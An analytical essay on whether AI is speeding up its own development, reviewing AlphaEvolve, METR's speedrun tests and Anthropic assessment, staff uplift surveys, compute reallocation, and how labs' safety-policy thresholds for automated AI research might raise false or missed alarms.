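Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an early case of AI improving its own training. AlphaEvolve is a coding agent built on Google's Gemini language models. The models propose changes to a program, and an automatic test runs and scores each new version. AlphaEvolve then uses promising versions as starting points for the next proposals. It can work on any problem where a computer can score the answer.

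One of those problems was speeding up a kernel (a small program that performs one type of calculation on a chip) used in training Gemini. AlphaEvolve made it 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also sped up a version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, by up to 32.5%, and found a scheduling rule that frees an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Optimizing a kernel used to take experts weeks, but with AlphaEvolve it took days of automated experiments.

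The Gemini models inside AlphaEvolve helped speed up the training of Gemini models, which is a real feedback loop, but the measured effect on training is very small. By Amdahl's law, if a 23% faster kernel saved 1% of the training time, that kernel took up only about 5% of it. Making the kernel instant would have sped up training by less than 1.06x. At seven ECI points per tripling of software efficiency, a 1% saving adds about 0.06 points. The time engineers saved may have mattered more, since they could spend it on other work.

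Cunningham and colleagues explain why gains of this type tend to run out. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. And if AI improves only one of two processes that training needs, the other eventually accounts for most of the cost. They call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls unless AI starts to improve the other process too. Kernels are a likely place for a spurt because a computer can test a new one cheaply, whereas a new network design is much more expensive to test, since it may work only at a large scale.

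A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the agent had gone from pilot tests to regular use, including in the design of Google's next AI chips. The agent found better rules for managing a cache (a small store of frequently used data) in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training, so it shows that AlphaEvolve had spread to more tasks but not whether its contribution to improving Gemini had grown.

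### Picking the low apples

Cunningham and Shetty offer an account of why an AI can make real discoveries and still leave the pace of research unchanged. They compare research to picking apples. A robot is cheap and picks quickly, but it can reach only the low branches. A person is slower and can reach the whole tree. If the robot can reach a share $\lambda$ of the apples, then

$$\text{share left} = \lambda\, e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)\, e^{-r_H x_H}$$

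Here $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and on the AI agent, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are how fast each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick.

Suppose people pick 10% of the remaining apples each month, and a new agent can reach 40% of them. The agent soon picks those, leaving 60%, and people go back to picking 10% of what remains each month. The agent gives a one-time jump, and running it again adds almost nothing because the apples it can reach are gone. So although one agent might match a week of human work, adding a second would not bring the total to two weeks. Cunningham and Shetty's rough estimates of how much human work an agent could match in March 2026 range from a week to a month.

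METR's follow-up on the speedrun fits this pattern. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each, mostly for computing power, and had them start from a record set in March 2026. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, made no gains that held up when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5% before levelling off. People needed roughly 16 hours for each 1%, so the better agents matched a few days of human labour. The contest's maintainer would have accepted many of the changes but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". However, METR tested agents working alone, and a person working with them might have achieved more.

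Extra attempts by the same models also had limited returns in another experiment. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes how two agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks, competing in a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

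Cunningham and Shetty's essay also includes the reply to the apple-picking account that the next robot is taller, meaning newer models can find improvements that earlier ones could not. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* provides good evidence for this. It describes 153 attempts by 18 models at the same version of the contest, without internet access. Each agent chose its own experiments, ran them and decided what to try next. The agents started from a script that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600. The table shows how much of that gap five of the models closed.

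| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the best run | Length of the best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |

GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5, and Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8, even with equal time. Results varied a lot between attempts, so small differences mean little. Most models found similar ideas, but the best ones tested them more carefully. They repeated borderline experiments before rejecting an idea and returned to failed ideas after other parts of the method had changed. This is some of the judgement that the perfect coding agent lacks, and it improved from one model to the next.

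None of the 18 models invented a fundamentally new method, though. They also still had plenty of easy improvements to find, since people had already shown that hundreds of steps could be removed. The starting point seems to matter a great deal. Opus 4.8 cut the number of steps by about 8% in this contest, but it cut training time by only 1.5% when METR started it from a recent record. The two contests measure different things, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gain was smaller from the recent record, as the apple-picking account predicts.

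AI that can make harder discoveries is not enough for self-sustaining acceleration either. The loop gain must also be above 1, meaning that each new model must add more to its successor's abilities than was added to its own. Whether it can depends on how many useful discoveries lie just beyond what current models can make.

Nobody has measured how many easy improvements are available to agents, and the number probably varies across AI research. Cunningham and Shetty think the main training run has relatively few left, because each test is slow and expensive. They expect more in areas such as prompts and the software around a model, where an agent can test many ideas cheaply. People also create more easy improvements, since a new human idea often leaves many small adjustments for an agent to find. Combined with frequent model releases, this could make a series of one-time jumps look like smooth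 progress.

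## What the measured AI speedups show

The best way to tell a feedback loop from a series of one-time jumps is to track how measured speedups change over time. In early 2025, AI made a group of programmers slower, and by late 2026 some of Anthropic's staff were reporting an uplift of about 12x. But hardly anyone has repeated the same measurement, so part of the rise may come from different people answering different questions.

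### From a slowdown to a reported 12x

In early 2025, METR ran an experiment that randomly assigned which tasks 16 open-source developers could use AI for. Tasks took about 20% longer with AI on average, although the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, attributes part of the slowdown to inexperience with AI. The models were also from the Claude 3.7 Sonnet generation, so the slowdown is a poor guide to AI in late 2026. The developers' misjudgment still matters because most later figures are self-reported.

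Trials have also become harder to run. According to Kwa, METR later could not measure the effect with a trial because developers were too reluctant to give up AI. Their reluctance suggests that AI had become valuable to them, but the developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping them.

METR's survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, also included a forecast. The median estimate of the gain in value was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5x. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) subtracts 1 from figures like these before extrapolating them, since 1x means no help. By that measure, the estimated gain more than tripled in the first year, from 0.3 to 1.0, and respondents expected it to grow by only half, to 1.5, in the next.

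The reported gain rises over time, but respondents gave all three answers in one sitting and relied on memory for the past. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had given at least two answers of 10x or more. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

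Anthropic has surveyed its own staff about several models. Fewer than 20 people answered for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. They were heavy users, and their median estimate was 2x. The survey for Opus 4.6 was just as small. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's use of the 4.6 survey in a risk report and concluded that the results were weak evidence because of the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

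In a larger survey in March 2026, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams gave a median estimate of 4x for Mythos Preview. Anthropic later explained that this compared their output with the model to their output without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording should exclude the extra tasks that inflate many speedup figures, though METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys count them regardless. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower. By November, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting about 12x with the company's internal models.

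The reported speedups of 2x, 4x and 12x do not form a consistent series, because they come from a handful of heavy users, a poll of 130 people and some informal remarks. Nobody knows whether people exaggerated by the same factor each time. If they did, the growth would still be real, and very fast.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic has a better series, which tracks how much code each engineer merges into the company's shared codebase. That amount stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. According to Kwa, it then reached 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic says the 8x figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

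In July 2026, Kwa estimated the labour uplift that this much code would imply. The simplest version of the calculation assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI speeds up nothing else, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. It combines code and other work in the same way that Greenblatt combines labour and experiment compute:

$$\text{labour uplift} = 8^{0.5} \times 1^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

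Kwa found that the answer hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and planning, because researchers would adjust how they spend their time. The table shows three cases that all fit the eightfold rise in code.

| How well code substitutes for other work | Coding speed per hour | Share of time spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
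| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 8x | 50% | 2.8x |
| Well (elasticity 3) | 4.2x | 95% | 3.1x |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers soon have enough of it and turn to other tasks. They would merge eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free a lot of their time. If code is a good substitute, they code nearly all day, so a much smaller speedup per hour produces the same amount. The two effects happen to cancel almost exactly when output rises about 7.4-fold, so the estimate is unusually stable at 8x and would be less stable at other values.

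The same reasoning counts against a rigid bottleneck. Half the work in the ten-day project is coding, so even instant coding could at most double the pace, and researchers could use at most twice as much code. If most of Anthropic's extra code is useful, some other part of the work must have become less of a constraint than that example assumes.

The argument is weakest on whether the code is useful. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as wordy as before, the real increase in code is about 4.4x. AI probably also speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Adjusting for both lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.8x and 2.1x. People may also write code that barely helps, because writing it now takes little effort or because they enjoy it. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a diagram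 of all the dependencies between a project's tasks.

Other errors would make the estimate too low. If AI also made the rest of the work 1.3x as fast, the simple calculation would give 3.2x. Kwa settles on about 2.5x and notes that some colleagues at METR disagree. In Greenblatt's model, an uplift of 2.5x would make software progress about 1.7x as fast and overall progress about 1.4x as fast.

The simple formula gives a labour uplift of 1.6x, 2.4x and 2.8x for the three quarters, in order. The uplift was still growing in mid-2026, but the largest increase came in the quarter when Anthropic began using Mythos Preview. Three quarters are too few to distinguish a steady rise from one big jump followed by a smaller one.

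### Tests that Anthropic repeats for each model

A few of Anthropic's measurements do use the same test each time. The company gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Opus 4 sped the code up about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

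Anthropic also tested models' judgement. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had gone down a wrong path, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate AI judge, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, which came about five months later, the figure was 64%. Since Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had erred, these scores do not show that the models have better judgement than researchers. The rise between models is better evidence that their judgement improved, provided the AI judge is reliable.

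These tests measure what the models can do, which may have little effect on how fast research goes. A 52x speedup on a small piece of code doesn't make research 52x faster, just as gains on GPU benchmarks didn't speed up research by the same factor. The tests do show that the tool kept getting better, unlike the imaginary coding agent that is perfect but never improves. METR's randomized comparison, in which people worked faster with Fable 5 than with Opus 4.6, suggests that some of the improvement reaches users.

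### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside assessment of AI's effect on a company's research is METR's, published in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

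The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x.

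The confidence interval covers only one way of analysing the scores, and other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1x to 2.9x. The figure drops to 1.4x when the analysis includes models from all developers, and METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case pooling models across developers could be misleading. Models are also close to full marks on a growing number of the benchmarks, and it is uncertain how well progress on well-specified tasks carries over to messier work.

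METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but considers that figure very uncertain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that progress was therefore about 1.7x as fast as it would have been without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If so, AI's share grew during the year, as one would expect if the speedup from AI was still increasing.

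Even so, METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon. Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace largely with AI as an assistant, so a large speedup may not require full automation.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. The missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also says that much of it was open to more than one interpretation, even for people who had seen all of it. Outsiders therefore cannot check METR's public statement,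 reported by Lorica, that it found no obvious bottleneck over the next year.

Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August 2026, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a figure above two described as plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

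A yearly average does not show whether the pace rose during the year. Mowshowitz argues that the scores of public models alone would fit a single step up when Mythos Preview arrived, with no change of pace before or after. Todd had considered several explanations for that step, including a fluke, an unusually large training run and a feedback loop. A large training run would be a one-time gain unrelated to AI doing research. Including Anthropic's newer internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x, and Mowshowitz thinks a single step no longer explains the scores. That seems right, but a second step would also fit the new scores.

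### How much help a doubling requires

Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, estimated that the doubling required a labour uplift of 4x to 9x at first and perhaps 10x after several months. The uplift has to keep increasing to sustain the doubled pace because the number of human staff still grows at about the old rate. Cotra finds it surprising that the 10x is close to the 12x that staff reported.

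This is the strongest argument that the gain at Anthropic was rising, because it does not depend on people's memory of how fast they used to work. It requires only that the pace stayed high for a year and that ideas get harder to find. But the agreement between 10x and 12x is limited evidence, because Cotra says the true requirement could be substantially more or less than 10x, and self-reports have been wrong before. The 12x figure is also far above the 2.5x that Kwa derived from merged code. Kwa's figure covers only help with coding in the second quarter of 2026, so newer models can explain some of the gap, but it would be surprising if they explained all of it.

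The argument also holds only if the extra software progress came from labour. If Anthropic had greatly increased its experiment compute at the same time, a much smaller labour uplift would be enough to produce that progress.

### Experiment compute as a rival explanation

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this is probably what happened. When AI helps researchers produce and code more ideas, each GPU available for testing becomes more valuable, so the company has a strong incentive to move more GPUs into research. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in experiment compute.

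Suppose AI makes researchers $K$ times as productive and the company responds by raising experiment compute by the same factor. In Greenblatt's model,

$$\text{software progress} \propto K^{0.55} \times K^{0.45} = K$$

Labour then accounts for 55% of the combined effect and experiment compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI. This reduces AI's direct share to 44% and attributes 36% to compute, leaving 20% unexplained.

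This greatly changes Cotra's calculation. With Greenblatt's constants, doubling overall progress requires software progress to go 2.5 times as fast. That would take a labour uplift of 5.3x if experiment compute stayed on its old path, but only 2.5x if experiment compute rose by the same factor. In the second case, Kwa's estimate would be enough to explain the doubling without the 12x figure.

Some of METR's interviews support the idea. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written digest of Tadepalli's post, quotes one researcher who could now "spam 10 ideas" to see what worked. Another researcher was no longer held up by code, only by ideas and compute.

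However, the 44% is a calculation of what a sensible company would have done. It does not use any record of what Anthropic did. Tadepalli assumes that each additional GPU costs the company as much as the last. In practice, the company has to buy scarce chips or take them away from training and from paying customers, and the cost probably rises. If it rises steeply, the company adds less experiment compute and AI gets more of the credit. Suppose experiment compute rises by $K^{a}$ instead of $K$. AI's share of the combined effect is then

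$$\frac{0.55}{0.55 + 0.45a}$$

The share is 55% with $a = 1$ and 80% with $a$ at about 0.3. The 80% figure would match METR's guess if experiment compute explained everything else. Tadepalli estimates that AI could get that much credit only if the cost rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of experiment compute.

A company might also have been too slow to reallocate its chips. For AI's share to reach 80%, Anthropic would have had to make less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because dividing up compute is among the most important decisions such companies make. METR's figure could also hold if labour mattered far more than compute, with an exponent near 0.9 instead of 0.55. But Epoch AI estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute, which is evidence against such a high exponent.

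METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% could both be right, depending on what counts as "due to AI". In Tadepalli's account, Anthropic moved compute into research because AI had made it more useful there. Without AI, the company would have had neither the labour uplift nor the extra experiments, so AI caused both in the ordinary sense. METR's figure could include the indirect effect of those extra experiments, while Tadepalli's leaves it out.

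The distinction still matters for feedback because the indirect effect has a limit. A company that spends a third of its compute on experiments can at most triple that share, and only by leaving no compute for training or customers. After that, experiment compute can grow no faster than the company's total supply. An acceleration that came largely from moving chips would then slow down unless new chips arrived faster, while a growing labour uplift would not face this limit. METR has seen internal data on how Anthropic uses its compute, but the public cannot tell how far METR's 80% estimate already accounts for this.

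### An acceleration that began in 2024

AI capabilities had already begun to rise faster before AI was much help with research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures of capability: an index of mathematics benchmarks, an index of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results and checked how well each one predicted later ones.

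Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures. Across those three, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The trend jumped at the switch to reasoning models and was about two to three times as steep afterward. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not trained their models for. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test for acceleration could have missed a change.

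The three measures that accelerated consist mainly of mathematics and programming tasks, where a computer can check the answer. Such tasks are suitable for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results. Progress may have been slower on work that is harder to check, including much of research.

Research done by AI probably contributed little to this acceleration. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, and METR's trial found that AI was still slowing down some experienced programmers in early 2025. A new training method is enough to explain the acceleration, just as the switch to GPUs explained a few years of faster growth in training compute. The 1.9x increase at Anthropic comes on top of that, because METR's baseline starts in March 2024 and already includes most of the change Epoch AI found.

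People who tracked METR's time horizon also saw growth speed up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. *METR Time Horizons*, a later forum post, put the growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributed the change to companies' rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning, and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, when that spending would be a sizable part of the total and could no longer grow so quickly. In mid-2026 Anthropic was still giving a doubling time of about four months, or eightfold growth a year, so any slowdown by then had been small.

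A gain like that can look like feedback for years, because it keeps growing while companies scale up the new method and fades only when they can't scale it any further. This is a reason to take METR's remaining 20% seriously, and to think it may be too low. Epoch AI's curves don't settle whether there is feedback. Two straight lines mean one change of pace, whereas a self-sustaining loop would produce a trend that keeps getting steeper, and several steepening curves predicted the results nearly as well as the two lines.

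### No speedup, one jump, a weak loop or a strong one

The evidence is now good enough to reject the idea that AI has not sped up research at Anthropic at all. The lower end of METR's confidence interval is 1.5x. The least favourable analysis gives 1.1x, but for it to be right, the merged code, the staff surveys and METR's redacted evidence would all have to be misleading. The case is weaker for the rest of the industry. METR's figure with all developers included is 1.4x, and no outsider has spent eleven weeks at another company to find out how much of that came from AI.

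A one-time gain also fits badly. In the growth model with $\lambda$ and $\beta$ equal to 1, labour uplift would have had to jump to about 27x in October 2025 for overall progress to average 1.9x over the following year. If ideas get harder to find as slowly as GATE assumes by default, the uplift would still have had to be about 8x on the first day. Anthropic's heavy users reported 2x in November 2025. Extra experiment compute would lower these requirements, but it would also have had to arrive all at once.

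A combination of several one-time gains is much harder to rule out. Reasoning models, larger training runs, a shift of chips into research and a better coding agent every few months could together produce a fast year even if AI did little to speed up its own development. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the acceleration is evidence that each gain helped bring about the next, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for the estimate.

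If there is a loop, the measured pace gives a rough idea of its strength. The table starts from the 1.9x estimate and shows, for each of three views of AI's share, the loop gain that would eventually hold progress at that speed. It assumes a return to research of 1.

| AI's share of the acceleration | Overall progress from AI | Software progress | Loop gain that would sustain it |
|---|---|---|---|
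| 44% (Tadepalli) | 1.4x | 1.6x | 0.4 |
| 80% (METR) | 1.7x | 2.1x | 0.5 |
| 100% | 1.9x | 2.4x | 0.6 |

All three are below the threshold of 1, but they assume that the pace has settled. If it is still climbing, the loop gain could be higher, even above 1, because a speedup that keeps growing would also pass through 2x. If part of the speedup is a one-time gain, the loop gain is lower.

As another rough check, the rise from 4x to 12x in the staff's own reports between March and October 2026 would increase research effort about 1.8-fold in Greenblatt's model. The old pace of progress was about seven ECI points a year from software and half as many from training compute. At twice that pace, Anthropic's models would have gained around 12 points in those seven months. Research effort would then have risen by about 5% per point, while a self-sustaining loop needs about 15%. So even the largest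 self-reported gains imply a loop gain of only about 0.3, unless the return to research is well above 1.

The public numbers therefore best fit a loop of moderate strength, though each number is so uncertain that a strong loop remains possible. Seeing whether the pace rises further or levels off over the next year would help to distinguish the two. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures for how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company allocates compute. Outsiders could use the compute figures to test Tadepalli's explanation against what the company did.

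## Whether a low threshold detects feedback or ordinary tooling

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its own warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration, a doubling of the pace of progress. A doubling alone does not show that a feedback loop caused it, so whether the threshold detects feedback depends largely on the conditions attached to it.

### How the companies word their thresholds

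Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the version that took effect in July 2026, the company can meet its threshold for automated AI research in either of two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions:

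- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to rise twice as fast as they would without significant AI contributions to research. The pace must also be twice that of the fastest stretch of progress, over at least three model generations, that the company has seen without such contributions.
- It is plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from the automation of research or engineering, rather than from extra staff, compute or general productivity, so that the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

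Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which training compute and software efficiency both triple, for a combined factor of nine. Twice that rate would be a factor of 81 in a year. If training compute still only triples, software efficiency has to rise 27-fold, which is three triplings instead of one. Software progress must then go three times as fast. In Greenblatt's model, with experiment compute on its old path, that takes a labour uplift of

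$$3^{1/0.55} \approx 7.4$$

Anthropic has kept the 2x figure since February 2026 but changed what it applies to. The policy first included a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 the company split it in two, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically speeding up "effective scaling". The February 2026 version referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic (2026) later acknowledged that readers could read this as either twice the progress in capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers, and in April it chose the capabilities meaning.

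Under the July revision, Anthropic will not count the threshold as met while overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that whatever is slowing progress might continue to cancel out AI's help. The company wrote that it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that it has found this difficult to turn into a workable test.

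OpenAI chose a higher number in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. A model reaches the most severe level of self-improvement if it leads to a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time such an improvement took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. A superhuman AI research scientist would also qualify. A lower level has no multiple and instead requires a model to help as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would.

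Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 does not specify a speedup multiple either. One of its two criteria is that AI has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. The other is that AI can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at a similar cost.

No government appears to have put a speedup multiple into a law or proposal. Chan and colleagues' *Measuring AI R&D Automation* lists decisions policymakers may still have to make, including matching regulatory thresholds to the actual pace of automation.

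### False alarms

Tools that never started a feedback loop should not cross a threshold that is only a number. The table tests this with the growth model ($\lambda$ and $\beta$ equal to 1, and research inputs that otherwise triple each year) and Greenblatt's split between software and training compute. For GPUs, it combines the lasting rise in the growth of training compute with a one-time jump in experiment compute that makes software progress 1.5x to 5.3x as fast on the first day. The coding tool is the hypothetical agent that writes perfect code and never improves. It gives a labour uplift of 2x if coding was half of researchers' work, and 10x if it was nine tenths.

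| Average overall progress, compared with no tool | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs, low estimate | 1.6x | 1.4x | 1.3x |
| GPUs, high estimate | 2.4x | 1.5x | 1.4x |
| Coding tool, 2x labour uplift | 1.2x | 1.05x | 1.01x |
| Coding tool, 10x labour uplift | 1.6x | 1.1x | 1.03x |

The GPU switch would have crossed a 1.5x threshold in its first year on either estimate, and a 2x threshold on the high one. These figures are rough, and they exaggerate the peak because researchers switched gradually. Still, a 1.5x threshold looks low enough for better hardware to cross.

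The coding tool is less of a problem because it would need a labour uplift of about 37x overnight for overall progress to average 2x over its first year. A 2x threshold on overall progress, measured over a full year, therefore filters out most one-time coding tools by itself. The same threshold would filter out very little if a company applied it to self-reported productivity, because Anthropic's heavy users were already reporting 2x with Opus 4.5.

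More recently, the acceleration that followed the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 would probably have crossed a bare 2x threshold, even though AI was still little help with research.

Anthropic's attribution condition excludes most of these cases. GPUs count as extra compute, and the acceleration from reasoning models came mainly from a new training method that people developed. Deep-learning frameworks are harder to classify because they automate a piece of engineering by deriving gradients, but Anthropic also excludes general productivity as a cause.

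However, a speedup that comes entirely from AI can still be a one-time gain. If the threshold were 1.5x, the coding tool with a 10x uplift would easily meet the attribution condition, even though most of its effect would be gone by the second year. The condition is also lenient, because automation only has to plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of Anthropic's acceleration would meet it, and Tadepalli's 44% might too.

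The clause about the trend leading to even greater acceleration comes closest to a test for feedback, but Anthropic gives no number or method for judging this. With a loop gain of 0.56, software progress would speed up for two or three years and then level off at about 2.3x the old pace. Someone who saw only the first year could reasonably expect greater acceleration and be right for a while, even though the loop could never sustain itself.

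METR's findings convinced Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) that better models add much more labour than expected, which makes full automation of AI research likely to come sooner. Davidson found them weaker evidence that progress would keep speeding up after full automation with compute held fixed. The recent doubling happened without an obvious compute bottleneck, which counts against the strictest bottleneck theories, but experiment compute could still become the limit later.

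Davidson also argues that doubts about AI's role are only partly reassuring. If AI labour did not cause the faster progress, progress must have been easier to make than people thought, and a higher return to research would strengthen any later feedback loop. This argument seems right for reasoning models. It fits less well with Tadepalli's explanation, since a company that moves chips into experiments makes more progress by putting more resources into research, without any change in the return.

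### Missed alarms

A strong loop may also look harmless at first. The next table shows when overall progress would pass three possible thresholds if a loop with a gain of 1.2 started from no uplift, with no delay and the same assumptions as before. Measuring a benchmark trend usually takes many months of data, so a company may know its average pace over the past year long before it knows its current pace.

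| Threshold | Current pace passes it after | Average over the past year passes it after |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 5 months | 10 months |
| 2x | 8 months | 12 months |
| 5x | 14 months | 18 months |

In this model, software efficiency becomes infinite after about 20 months. Delays in a real loop would prevent that and lengthen the timetable, but a yearly average would still lag behind the current pace. In the model, the current pace is about 4x by the time the yearly average passes 2x. Lowering the threshold from 2x to 1.5x gives less than three extra months of warning, while measuring the current pace instead of the yearly average gives about five. Measuring progress faster may therefore be more useful than lowering the threshold.

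Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, makes the related point that benchmark scores arrive only after the research behind them has happened. This lag is a good reason for Anthropic to let an expected doubling meet the threshold as well as an observed one.

The July revision can miss feedback in a different way. Suppose the loop gain is 0.56, but hiring slows and chips are scarce, so staff and experiment compute grow 1.6-fold a year instead of threefold. Software progress would settle at its old pace, so the speedup measured against that pace would be 1x. If the loop gain stays at 0.56, Anthropic's reasoning holds, because progress won't speed up until the other inputs recover. But new models might strengthen the loop in the meantime. With inputs growing this slowly, the loop gain would have to reach almost 0.8 before software progress settled at twice its old pace, and by then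 a small further rise would have a large effect.

A loop might also work only on tasks that are easy to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes new METR tests that include more work requiring judgement. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet some capabilities were still improving exponentially, and reinforcement learning was driving the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

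If an index gave equal weight to checkable and open-ended tasks, and only the checkable ones sped up, progress on them would have to triple before the average doubled. Whether a feedback loop confined to checkable tasks is dangerous depends on how much of AI research those tasks make up. If most improvements come from optimizing code and running well-defined experiments, such a loop could speed up research a great deal before human judgement limited the pace.

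Lorica notes that much of Anthropic's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Such evidence would reveal a narrow feedback loop quickly, but it could make the loop look broader than it is.

### How Anthropic came to meet its threshold

In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do all the research. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Anthropic itself wrote in February that ruling out that its threshold at the time, the automation of entry-level research, had been reached required more subjective judgement than it would like.

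According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, making those tests less informative. The company estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that the company was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speedup of 2025, but thought AI was a key reason the faster pace had continued.

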